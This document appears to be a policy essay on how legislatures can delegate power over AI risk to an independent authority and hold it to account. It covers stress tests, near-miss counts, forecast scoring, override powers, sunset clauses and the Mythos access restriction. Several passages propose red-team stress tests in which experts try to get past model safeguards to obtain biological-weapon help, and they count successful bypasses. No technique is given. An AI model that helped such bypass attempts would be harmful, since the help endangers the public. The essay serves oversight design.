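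The sealed annex is probably the best starting point, with reviewers with security clearance to check it and a release date for each item that will eventually be safe to publish. Legislators should choose some of the reviewers, because the body could otherwise choose only people friendly to it.

### A sample statement of reasons

The statement below and its figures are invented. The statement applies the limit from the better of the two sample mandates, which is an added 0.01 percentage points a year for all released models combined.

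> **Statement of reasons for Line 1: help with biological weapons**
>
> 1. **Decision.** Developers must have effective safeguards before releasing a model if novices who use it complete our laboratory stand-in task at least a third more often than novices who use only a search engine.
> 2. **Law.** The legislature set the 0.01-point limit, and we may not change it.
> 3. **Evidence.** We estimate that 50 people a year try to make such a weapon, and that each has a 3% chance of completing each of four steps. A model that raised every chance by a third, to 4%, would add about 0.009 points. With a search engine, 30% of novices complete our task. A trial with 360 novices in each group would usually detect a rise to 40%.
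> 4. **Judgments.** Experts estimated that between 20 and 200 people try each year, and we used the median. If the true number is above 57, this line is too loose. We also assume that the task represents all four steps equally well, which we cannot prove.
> 5. **Objections.** Two developers said that the line would delay useful research tools. We agree that it may, but the legislature put the risk limit first. We will accept restricting a model to vetted laboratories as a safeguard. A university group said that several models below the line could together exceed the limit. We assume that attackers rely on whichever model helps them most, and will lower the line if we find that they gain by combining models.
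> 6. **Withheld evidence.** A sealed annex describes the task, because publishing it would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Three reviewers appointed by the legislature have read the annex. Two agree that it supports paragraph 3. The third thinks the task is too easy, and we are publishing that opinion with this statement.
> 7. **Review.** Anyone affected may challenge this decision in court within 60 days, and the court may read the annex. We will reconsider the line within a year, or sooner if new evidence indicates that more than 57 people try each year.

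## Holding a body to account for a harm that has never happened

Suppose an AI authority has existed for ten years, and in that time nobody has used an AI model to kill thousands of people. The authority's safeguards may have stopped an attack. It may also have been lucky, or the danger may never have existed, in which case it delayed useful models for nothing. Legislators need to know which of these is true to judge the authority, but the lack of attacks barely helps them find out.

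### What ten quiet years prove

If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of ten years without one is

*(1 − p)¹⁰*

| Yearly risk | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 26% | 5% |

Statisticians commonly rule out a risk only if it would have made the observed record less than 5% likely. By that standard, ten years without the harm rule out only yearly risks above about 26%. Showing that the risk is below 1% a year would take about 299 such years, and showing that it is below 0.01%, the limit in the better sample mandate, would take about 30,000.

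Suppose a careful regulator leaves a 0.1% risk of harm each year and a careless one leaves 1%. Their chances of getting through ten years without harm are about 99% and 90%. Someone who initially thought a regulator was equally likely to be careful or careless should be only 52% sure, after ten years without harm, that it was careful.

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence. It is nearly ten times as likely under the careless regulator as under the careful one, so the same person should be about 91% sure that the regulator was careless. There would still be a 9% chance of blaming careful people for bad luck, and the evidence would come too late to protect the victims.

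These calculations also assume that the risk stays the same for ten years. AI models change so quickly that several years without harm from old models provide little evidence about the risk from the newest ones.

Sometimes another country provides the missing comparison. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. Companies sold it in West Germany and dozens of other countries, where it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Americans could then see what Kelsey had prevented. An AI authority is less likely to get such a comparison, because an engineered epidemic that began abroad would probably spread to the authority's own country.

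### Whether voters reward prevention

Politicians can change an insulated body's mandate, but they have more reason to defend the body if voters reward them for preventing disasters.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared the vote for the president's party in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters over the previous three years, using data from more than 3,000 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defenses, and controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

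An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party in a county by about 0.77 percentage points. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. These are averages, so the next project might prevent less. The government nonetheless spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

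Healy and Malhotra also found that voters rewarded relief only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes either, so the lack of votes for prevention may not mean that voters don't care about it.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to spend more on disasters. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Voters approved 82% of the 11 statewide referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures put to them between 1990 and 2022, slightly more than the usual share for such referendums.

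Both studies could be right if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. The survey told respondents what each governor had done, but television news is more likely to show a relief truck than a flood wall that worked. An AI authority might therefore win some support by publicizing its work. Unlike flood walls, which annoy few people, the authority would delay products that people want. Politicians would hear complaints about the delays long before they had proof of the benefits, so they need evidence that does not depend on a disaster.

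### A standard of resilience

Financial regulators face a similar problem, because banking crises are rare. Judging regulators by the number of crises would also encourage them to be too strict. Clara Furse, then a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, pointed out that weakening banks might remove the risk of a crisis but would defeat the purpose of the policy, because the economy needs banks that can lend. An AI authority could similarly prevent every catastrophe involving a newly released model by forbidding all releases.

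Tucker (2015), in *Microprudential versus Macroprudential Supervision*, wants a standard of resilience that outsiders can check. The financial system should be able to take a shock of a given size and still provide payments, credit and insurance. Setting the standard requires three things:

- how much risk of a crisis society will tolerate
- a model of how losses spread through the system
- an estimate of how often shocks occur and how large they are

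Experts can investigate the losses and the shocks, but Tucker leaves elected politicians to decide how much risk to tolerate. He is more relaxed about central bankers defining price stability, because economists generally think that low inflation does not reduce long-run growth. Nobody yet knows whether a safer financial system makes a country poorer in the long run. AI safeguards may well have that effect, so the same argument for leaving the choice to politicians applies to them.

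In a stress test, regulators imagine a severe recession and calculate how much each bank would lose. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* describes the 2025 scenario, in which the British economy shrinks by 5%, unemployment reaches 8.5%, house prices fall by 28% and the Bank's interest rate rises to 8%. Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025) reports that the big lenders' main capital ratio, which compares their cushion against losses with the riskiness of their assets, fell from 14.5% to 11% in the test, and that no lender had to strengthen its position.

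The Bank publishes both the scenario and the results, so a critic can argue that a 28% fall in house prices is too mild. Tucker regards this openness as essential. Bank supervisors long believed that their work had to stay confidential, a view Tucker calls "dangerous nonsense" if they also want independence. If supervision must be secret, he would put it under political control or have it answer to a legislative committee sworn to secrecy, like those that oversee intelligence agencies. Much of an AI authority's evidence would be secret, so the authority would probably need such a committee as well as published tests.

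An AI stress test could measure how well safeguards withstand a determined attacker. For example, the law might require every released model's safeguards to hold for four weeks against ten experts trying to get the model's help with a biological weapon. Each year the authority would publish the scenario, the number of models whose safeguards held, and how long the other models' safeguards lasted.

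### How a stress test can become too easy

Banks, like AI developers, can prepare for a test without becoming safer. In *The Design and Governance of Financial Stability Regimes*, Tucker explains that if banks know how a regulator measures risk, they will buy the riskiest assets that the regulator does not consider risky. American banks did this in the late 1970s and early 1980s by lending heavily to the governments of developing countries, several of which then stopped paying.

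Regulators therefore keep their stress test models secret. Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* argues that the tests would be nearly useless if the Fed had to publish its models in advance. Kupiec's *A regulatory stress test to-do list* objects that secrecy stops outsiders from checking the models, so little is known about their accuracy. Tucker admits he has no solution, except perhaps very harsh penalties for gaming. An AI authority could at least treat its tests like its other secret evidence, with security-cleared reviewers and delayed release.

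Regulators can also make a test easier. Deloitte's *Key takeaways from the 2025 BCST* concludes that the Bank of England's changes made its 2025 test less severe overall. The capital ratio fell by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.2 in the 2019 test, and the Bank used a lower pass mark. The Bank made some of the changes because new accounting rules would otherwise have raised capital requirements unnecessarily. Even a fall of 5.2 points would have left the banks' capital ratio at 9.3%, well above the 6.2% minimum.

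But the Bank then cited the results when it decided to lower its capital benchmark. According to Morningstar's *Bank of England’s Lowering of Capital Requirements Highlights UK Banking System Resilience*, the benchmark will fall from around 14% of risk-weighted assets to around 13% in January 2027. The public needs to know how much of a good result comes from stronger banks and how much from an easier test. A body that changes its test should therefore publish that year's results under both the old and new versions.

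A test can also miss the companies where the risk is. In 2022 falling bond prices forced British pension funds to sell government bonds quickly, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of bonds to stop the fall, and bought about £19 billion. ORF America's *How ‘resilience’ became global finance’s mirage of strength* uses this case to argue that regulators measure resilience where they have power and miss risks elsewhere. The Bank is now testing private equity and private credit, but PE Insights' *BoE targets resilience of $16tn private markets with first-ever sector-wide stress test* notes that the Bank cannot force firms to take part. An AI authority should report which important developers it could not test.

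### Near misses and drills

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters, so changes in their number show up sooner. Suppose an authority learns of 20 cases a year in which someone gets around a model's safeguards and obtains dangerous help, and experts think one such case in 1,000 would lead to an attack. The risk of an attack is then about 2% a year, and it falls to about 0.5% if the number of cases falls to 5. The one-in-1,000 figure is a guess, but legislators can see within a year or two that cases have fallen by three-quarters.

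An authority could also reduce the number of near misses it records by looking less hard or by defining them more narrowly. Companies have a similar reason not to report them. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and the US regulator generally does not penalize people for honest mistakes that they report promptly. AI companies could have similar protection. Legislators should also have independent testers make the same number of attempts to get around safeguards every year, so that the count does not depend on who chooses to report.

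Drills show whether people can respond when something goes wrong. In 2015, news organizations reported that undercover inspectors had carried fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. There had been no attack like September 11 in the nearly 14 years since, but the screening was evidently poor.

An AI authority could run a drill in which it tells a developer at night that a model's safeguards have failed, and time how long the developer takes to cut off access. A developer that knows the date will have its best staff waiting, and an authority that wants a good result can pick an easy scenario, so outside inspectors should choose the date and the scenario. They should also test the authority itself, for example by reporting an imaginary attack and timing how long its members take to meet.

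### Scoring forecasts

Under Tucker's design precepts, which Money and Banking reprints, an independent agency should publish data that lets others evaluate its forecasts afterwards. An AI authority cannot wait for a catastrophe to test its estimates, but it can forecast events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as whether outside testers will break a new safeguard within 30 days or whether the next version of a model will cross a capability threshold.

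The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a forecast was from the outcome:

*score = (forecast − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. If the authority predicts an 80% chance that testers will break a safeguard, it scores 0.04 if they succeed and 0.64 if they fail. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

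The authority could get an excellent score by asking itself easy questions. A 99% forecast that some company will release an AI model next year would almost certainly score 0.0001. Outsiders should therefore set the questions, and independent forecasters should answer the same ones, so that legislators can see whether the authority does any better.

Even a fair contest does not test the most important number, the estimated probability of a catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, where zero is perfect. Both look almost perfect, although one risk is ten times the other. The scores can show whether the authority understands particular steps in its risk model, such as how often safeguards fail, but not whether its estimate for the whole chain of steps is right. Jackson and colleagues list validating AI risk models as one of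 the field's open problems.

### Repeating decisions with a second panel

Legislators can also check whether the authority's decisions depend too much on who makes them. Each year, a second panel of experts could receive the evidence from 40 past decisions, without learning what the authority decided, and decide each case independently.

The two groups will sometimes agree by chance. If each approves 90% of models at random, they will agree on 82% of them:

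*0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82*

Agreement on 34 of 40 decisions, or 85%, is therefore barely better than chance. Legislators should pay more attention to borderline cases, where agreement is harder to reach.

The authority could improve its result by choosing like-minded experts or leaving awkward evidence out of the files, so someone else should choose the experts and prepare the files. Two panels can also make the same mistake, so the organizers of the second panel could include a few files on models whose abilities they already know, such as a harmless model with some alarming test results. Airport X-ray machines can check whether screeners are paying attention in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons among the real bags.

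### Counting false alarms

An authority raises a false alarm when it holds back a model that would have been safe to release. These mistakes are hard to count, because a model nobody can use produces little evidence about whether it is safe. Independent testers could retest held-back models more slowly and thoroughly. If a foreign company releases a similar model, researchers can look for signs that attackers found it useful, although a few months without such signs would prove little.

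The authority could hide false alarms by privately persuading developers to withdraw their models before it makes a decision. It should therefore report withdrawals as well as refusals, and the number of days from each application to release. Developers, in contrast, have an incentive to exaggerate the losses from a delay. Outside economists could estimate those losses, including benefits that users missed as well as lost sales.

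### Whether Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Under Project Glasswing, these organizations used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic itself decided to restrict access, but an AI authority would have to make similar decisions.

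People quickly disagreed about whether the danger was real. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a skeptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin, whom critics had accused of alarmism, was "50/50" on the question. People would have to agree on what "overstated" means before they could score that forecast.

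Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two skills, one of which is exploiting a flaw somebody has already found. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

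Skeptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that several of the tests were too easy to show a difference between the two models. The lack of a catastrophe so soon after a release is also very weak evidence.

The evidence was less clear for the other skill, finding new flaws. Among 21 notable organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, which had already been heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

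Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test the model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Better evidence on four questions would help show whether the restriction was right:

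1. **Does the model find more flaws for the same money?** Researchers could give Mythos Preview and the best earlier model the same code and the same budget. If the earlier model found nearly as many real flaws, the restriction did little to stop attackers from finding them.
2. **Can it break into a well-defended network?** Repeated failure in realistic tests would suggest that the restriction was stricter than necessary.
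3. **Did defenders use the extra time?** If they fixed most of the serious flaws before attackers could get a similar model, the restriction probably prevented some attacks. If they fixed few, it mainly postponed the danger.
4. **What happened to everyone else?** Attacks on excluded organizations, through flaws that Mythos Preview could have found for them, would suggest that Anthropic should have shared it more widely.

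The evidence available by June supports at least a temporary restriction, mainly because the model is good at exploiting software flaws. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it and target people who haven't installed it yet. A model that writes attacks quickly gives those people less time to install the fix. Epoch AI expected that wide access to such abilities would force companies to fix flaws much faster. The evidence doesn't show how long the restriction should have lasted or whether Anthropic chose the right organizations.

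If later tests show that Mythos Preview fails against good defenses, the restriction will have been unnecessary, but it may still have been reasonable given what Anthropic knew in April. Reviewers should judge a decision by the evidence available at the time. They should also ask whether the people who made the decision later looked for evidence that could prove them wrong.

### An annual report on both kinds of error

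An authority that reports only the dangerous models it missed can improve its record by blocking more harmless ones. Its annual report to the legislature should therefore cover both kinds of error. The entries below are invented.

| Subject | Example entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | Rechecks of 20 of the 60 released models found 1 over a line without effective safeguards | Independent testers |
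| Harmless models held back | Longer tests of all 12 held-back models found 4 below every line; the average delay was 70 days | Independent testers |
| Withdrawals | Developers withdrew 5 models before a decision | Developers |
| Stress test | Safeguards held for four weeks on 51 of 60 models, or on 47 under last year's harder test | Independent testers |
| Near misses | 14 of 1,000 attempts to get around safeguards succeeded, down from 22 | Independent testers |
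| Drill | The developer took 9 hours to cut off access; the target was 4 | Outside inspectors |
| Forecasts | The authority's average score was 0.16; independent forecasters scored 0.19 on the same questions | Outside scorers |
| Second panel | The panel agreed with 37 of 40 decisions; chance alone would give about 33 | A panel chosen by the legislature |
| Gaps | Two important developers were outside the authority's reach | The authority |

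Small samples give imprecise estimates. If one model in a sample of 20 from a total of 60 is dangerous, the estimate for all 60 is about three, but the true number could easily be as low as one or higher than ten.

Legislators should read the first two entries together. Suppose the next report estimates that the authority released one dangerous model and held back 15 harmless ones. The authority has probably become stricter, but it may be no better at telling dangerous models from harmless ones. If the total risk was already below the legal limit, the extra delays violated its mandate to keep costs low. If the risk was above the limit, the authority was right to become stricter, and legislators who dislike the delays should debate the limit.

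## Keeping the power to reverse the delegation

Legislators who conclude from an annual report that the authority is making bad decisions need a way to change those decisions. If they can overrule the authority whenever they like, its rules are no more believable than a minister's promise, but if they never can, voters have to live with decisions that no election can change.

Tucker notes that a legislature can always amend or repeal the law that created the body. This can be very slow, so legislatures often add other ways to take back power. One is an override, which lets elected politicians set aside a body's decision. Another is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it (Americans call the renewal reauthorization).

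### Making an override expensive

In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), the economist Susanne Lohmann worked out how a government could keep an override without undermining its promise to delegate. In her model, the government can overrule its central bank but incurs a penalty for doing so. The penalty should be large enough to deter the government in ordinary years and small enough that the threat of an override is credible in a disaster.

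The earlier inflation formula can show how this works. Each point of surprise inflation was worth 4 units to the government, so it wanted 4% inflation. Suppose the central bank wants 0%. The government's gain from overruling the bank is

*gain = ½ × (inflation the government wants − inflation the bank sets)²*

which is ½ × 4² = 8. If an override costs the government at least 8, overruling the bank brings no net gain, and inflation stays at 0%.

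Now suppose that one year in twenty brings a crisis in which each point of surprise inflation is worth 10 units. The government then wants 10% inflation and would gain 50 by overruling a bank that held it at 0%. The bank knows this, so it raises inflation to 6%. Overruling the bank would then gain the government only 8, so it doesn't do so.

People agree on wages before they know whether a crisis is coming, so they expect the average of ordinary and crisis years.

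| Cost of an override | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in a crisis | Inflation people expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 10% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 2% | 8% | 2.3% |
| 8 | 0% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If there is no penalty for overriding the bank, the outcome is the same as having no bank. With a penalty of 50, the bank keeps its promise perfectly but does nothing to help in a crisis. With a penalty of 8, people expect almost no inflation and the bank still responds to a crisis.

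*Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique* (Geraats, 2005) shows that the government in this kind of model never uses its override, because the bank always gives way just enough to avoid one. The government might use it if the bank misjudged what the government wanted. An unused override may therefore be working well, or it may be so hard to use that everyone ignores it.

In practice, nobody can set exactly how much a government loses by overruling a technical body. Geraats suggests that it might damage its reputation for low inflation or lose votes. But a president who had campaigned against AI rules might gain votes by overruling an AI authority, so legislators could not rely on such losses as a deterrent and would have to make the procedure for overruling the authority demanding.

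Geraats also finds that a central bank can protect itself through secrecy. If only the bank knows what is happening in the money market, the government cannot tell whether a high interest rate reflects the bank's dislike of inflation or a sensible response to events. The government also doesn't know what to do instead, so it hesitates to interfere. Geraats gives the example of the Fed under Paul Volcker, whose "monetary veil" helped hold off Congress during the painful fight against inflation that began in 1979. An AI authority that feared being easily overridden would have the same reason to keep its test results vague. Geraats advises countries to make a central bank independent before demanding that it share its economic information.

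### Overrides in Canada, Britain and Australia

Canada's override grew out of a dispute in 1961, when the government tried to remove the Bank of Canada's governor, James Coyne, after clashing with him over tight monetary policy. Coyne resigned, and his successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could overrule the bank if it did so openly. Parliament put this into law in 1967. The *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) requires the finance minister to consult the governor and get the cabinet's approval before issuing a written directive, which must be specific and state how long it lasts.

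In Britain, section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the Treasury override the Bank by order. The Treasury must first consult the governor and be satisfied that "extreme economic circumstances" require the direction. While in force, the order suspends the Bank's usual objective of stable prices.

Australia has the most elaborate procedure, set out in the *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (Federal Register of Legislation, as it stood in March 2025). The Treasurer (the finance minister) and the central bank's board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board writes a statement of its view. The Governor-General, acting on ministers' advice, may then order a different policy, and the Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for that policy.

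| | Canada | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A disagreement over monetary policy | Extreme economic circumstances | A disagreement over what is best for Australians |
| Publicity | Official gazette at once, Parliament within 15 days | The order goes to Parliament | The order and both sides' statements go to Parliament within 15 sitting days |
| Parliament's vote | None | The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it | None |
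| Time limit | Set in each directive | Three months | None |
| Known use | None | None by 2020 | None by 2024 |

Britain's version is the hardest to abuse, although it has gaps. The Treasury itself judges whether circumstances are extreme, the 28 days do not include long parliamentary breaks, and section 19 does not expressly stop the Treasury from issuing a new order when the old one expires. Australia's version gives the public more information, because people can read the board's argument alongside the government's. A legislature could combine the two versions.

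The United States has no comparable legal power over interest rates, but presidents have pressured the Fed informally. *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?* (Pino, 2025) recalls that President Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to stimulate the economy before the 1972 election. Nixon did not have to sign an order or explain anything to Congress. Burns complied, and inflation rose in 1973.

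Salib and Skinner (2020), in *Executive Override of Central Banks*, therefore suggest that a narrow legal override could protect a central bank better than no override. Courts can review whether a government used the power lawfully, and legislators can question ministers about it. This is plausible, but a government with a formal override can still apply private pressure, and the threat of an override may make that pressure more effective. In Lohmann's model, the bank gives way before the government issues any order that could be published. A law could partly fix this by requiring a technical body to disclose every attempt by ministers to influence a particular decision.

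### Australia's debate over repeal

In November 2023 the Australian government introduced a bill to repeal the override, as an independent review of the Reserve Bank had recommended. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*, Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, argued to a Senate inquiry that no government had ever used the power, that similar countries lacked one, and that it belonged mainly to ministers, even though Parliament could always pass a law instead. The Australian Treasury listed Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union as places without such a power, but did not include Canada or Britain.

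Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the bank, replied that without the override a government in a crisis would rush a law through Parliament. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, expected ministers to pressure board members in private instead. The economist Steven Hamilton cited the 1930s, when the head of the central bank refused to lend the government money for extra spending to fight the Depression, and ministers could not overrule the refusal.

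The override has never been used, but that is a weak reason to repeal it, since a well-designed override would rarely or never be needed. De Brouwer's point about ministers is a stronger reason, but Parliament could address it by requiring a vote, as Britain does.

Another weakness is that any disagreement can trigger Australia's override, so people can demand it whenever they dislike an ordinary rate decision. Super Review's *Chalmers considers overriding RBA to secure Greens support* quotes Nick McKim, a Greens senator, urging the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, to use the override to cut interest rates immediately during the campaign around the bill. The government refused, even though it needed the Greens' votes, which suggests that an override would have been politically damaging.

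The Greens later dropped their demand for a rate cut but got the government to keep the override, according to Investor Daily's *RBA slated for 1 March transformation*. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* replaced only the section's opening subsection, on keeping the government informed, with a similar duty. Chalmers had offered to keep the override with new limits, but the section as it stood in March 2025 contained none.

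### Why one house of Congress cannot overrule an agency

Congress once had a simple way to override agencies. Many laws allowed either the House of Representatives or the Senate alone to veto an agency's decision. In 1974 an immigration judge allowed Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student whose visa had expired, to stay in the United States. The House vetoed that decision in December 1975, along with five others from a list of 340.

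In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto by seven votes to two. It reasoned that the House had legislated by changing Chadha's legal rights, and that the Constitution requires legislation to pass both houses and go to the president, who can sign or veto it. Justice Byron White wrote in dissent that nearly 200 laws contained similar vetoes. Without them, he argued, Congress would have to either stop delegating or give up control of what agencies did with their power.

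Since 1996, Congress has had a faster procedure for repealing new agency rules, and a Senate minority cannot use endless debate to block it. A repeal still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Presidents rarely agree to repeal their own administration's rules, so Congress used the procedure successfully only once before 2017. Congress could probably use it against an AI authority's new capability line, but not against a decision about a single model.

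The ruling makes it much harder for Congress to rein in a body that the president supports. Presidents who dislike a body's decision have less need for an override, because they can probably dismiss its members.

### What happens when a power expires

Sunset clauses put the burden on a power's supporters, who must win a new vote before it expires. From 2007, the US government required chemical plants to guard against terrorists stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. About 3,200 high-risk sites needed security plans and inspections. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the program expired on July 28. Inspectors lost their power to enforce the rules, and two years later Congress had not restored it.

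The program had about as much support as any policy can get, but a single senator's objection made Congress miss the deadline. An AI authority with the same kind of sunset clause could lose its power to stop dangerous models even if nearly every legislator wanted it to keep that power.

Renewals of surveillance law have gone differently. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, and some messages from Americans are collected too, without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Before each of the last two renewals, Congress missed its own deadline and passed a short extension.

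Congress seriously debated the 2024 renewal. The House split 212 to 212 on whether agents should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages, so the proposal failed by one vote. Congress added some limits on searches and renewed the law for only two years, which set up the same debate for April 2026. Unlike the chemical program, this one would not have ended immediately if Congress had missed the deadline, because a court had approved another year of collection.

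A deadline does little if legislators do not know what they are renewing. In 2011 Congress extended a section of the Patriot Act for four years with few changes. The government was secretly using that section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, as Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013. When the section came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The deadline gave opponents the leverage to change the law, but they also needed the leaked information.

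### Whether renewal leads to a real review

Some of the best evidence comes from American states. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states followed within a few years. Several later dropped or suspended their laws, partly because reviewing so many agencies took too much time. Texas kept its system and gave it a permanent staff, who normally review each agency every 12 years. Its reviews have led to the outright abolition of about 40 agencies since 1977 and the reorganization of many more.

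Expiry dates in Congress often have no consequences, so legislators can safely miss them. Congress is supposed to authorize a program before funding it, but it can fund a program whose authorization has expired. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that Congress had provided more than $500 billion that year for activities with expired authorizations.

*How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) responds to *Delegation and Time*, an article by the legal scholars Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker on the problem of agencies using powers that Congress granted long ago. The Regulatory Review piece reports evidence from the Interior Department that holding hearings before passing a law and setting deadlines in it made the agency more likely to respond to Congress. Legislators may therefore gain some control by paying attention, without threatening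 to close the agency.

A useful review seems to need staff, information and a consequence for missing the deadline. The consequence should not be so severe that legislators renew the power without reading the review. For example, a legislature will probably renew an AI authority unchanged if the only alternative is having no controls on dangerous models.

### Downey's case for continuing control

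The political theorist Leah Downey thinks legislatures should do far more than keep a right to intervene. In *Democratizing Money* (2021), Downey argues that fixed limits on a central bank are not enough, because legislators gradually stop using their power, then stop imagining what they could do with it, and everyone comes to share the bank's view of what is possible. Downey's remedy is "iterative governance", in which the legislature regularly uses its power over policy. Under this approach, Congress would periodically renew the Fed's charter and give it yearly guidance on where credit should go. According to Just Money's *Current Scholarship*, Downey argues in a later book, *Our Money* (2024), that the economic benefits of central bank independence do not outweigh its harm to democracy.

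Renewing charters is an old American practice. Congress let the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811 by a single vote in each house. The Fed also began with a 20-year charter in 1913, but Congress made it permanent in 1927. Otherwise the charter would have come up for renewal during the banking collapse of 1933.

Hughes, in *Banking on Democracy*, replies that Congress already adjusts the Fed often. Since 1980 it has changed which banks the Fed regulates, ordered stress tests and let the Fed buy corporate debt. More frequent intervention would cost time and make the Fed less effective. Pino adds that democracies deliberately put some things beyond regular votes, since nobody wants Congress to reauthorize free speech every few years. The comparison is a little unfair to Downey, because free speech protects people from the government and a central bank is part of it. (Pino concedes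 that monetary policy is less important than the Bill of Rights.)

Frequent renewal also invites lobbying. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in *Lasting Legislation* (2011) that temporary laws give politicians repeated chances to extract support from the people who benefit from those laws. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it about 16 times before making it permanent in 2015, so companies had to keep asking for it. A body that needs renewal may also lobby for itself. In 1833, while the Second Bank of the United States was fighting to survive, Senator Daniel Webster reminded the Bank's president that his retainer from the Bank had not been "renewed or refreshed as usual".

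AI companies have far more money than Webster's bank had, and a developer that expects a friendlier law next year may delay its safeguards. But Downey is right that legislators may forget how to use a power they never exercise. A legislature regulating AI could deal with both problems by voting regularly on the risk limit and leaving decisions about individual models to the authority. Legislators would then have to keep making the value choice, but a company could not ask them to approve its product.

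### How Article 97 works

The European Union's AI Act contains a delegation that is easy to renew and easy to stop. Under Article 97, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission may change certain parts of the Act by itself. One is the training compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's power works as follows:

1. **Term.** The power lasts five years from August 1, 2024.
2. **Report.** The Commission must report on the power at least nine months before the term ends, so by about November 1, 2028.
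3. **Tacit renewal.** The power continues for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, opposes this at least three months before the end, by about May 1, 2029.
4. **Revocation.** Either institution can end the power at any time, but changes already in force remain valid.
5. **Objection.** After the Commission adopts a change, each institution has three months to block it and can extend this by another three.

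Either institution can act alone, which is the kind of veto that *Chadha* forbids in the United States, but it needs a large majority to do so. In the Parliament, more than half of all members (at least 361 of the 720) must vote to object, so being absent has the same effect as supporting the Commission.

Tacit renewal avoids what happened to the American chemical program, because the power continues if legislators do nothing. But this also means they can let it continue for decades without thinking about it. The Commission's report helps a little, but nobody has to vote on it. A legislature could require a vote on the report and let the power continue if the vote did not take place.

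### How often to review an AI authority

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model can complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. If that continues, the growth between reviews is

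*growth = 2^(months between reviews ÷ 3.6)*

| Time between reviews | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times |
| 5 years | 16.7 | 100,000 times |

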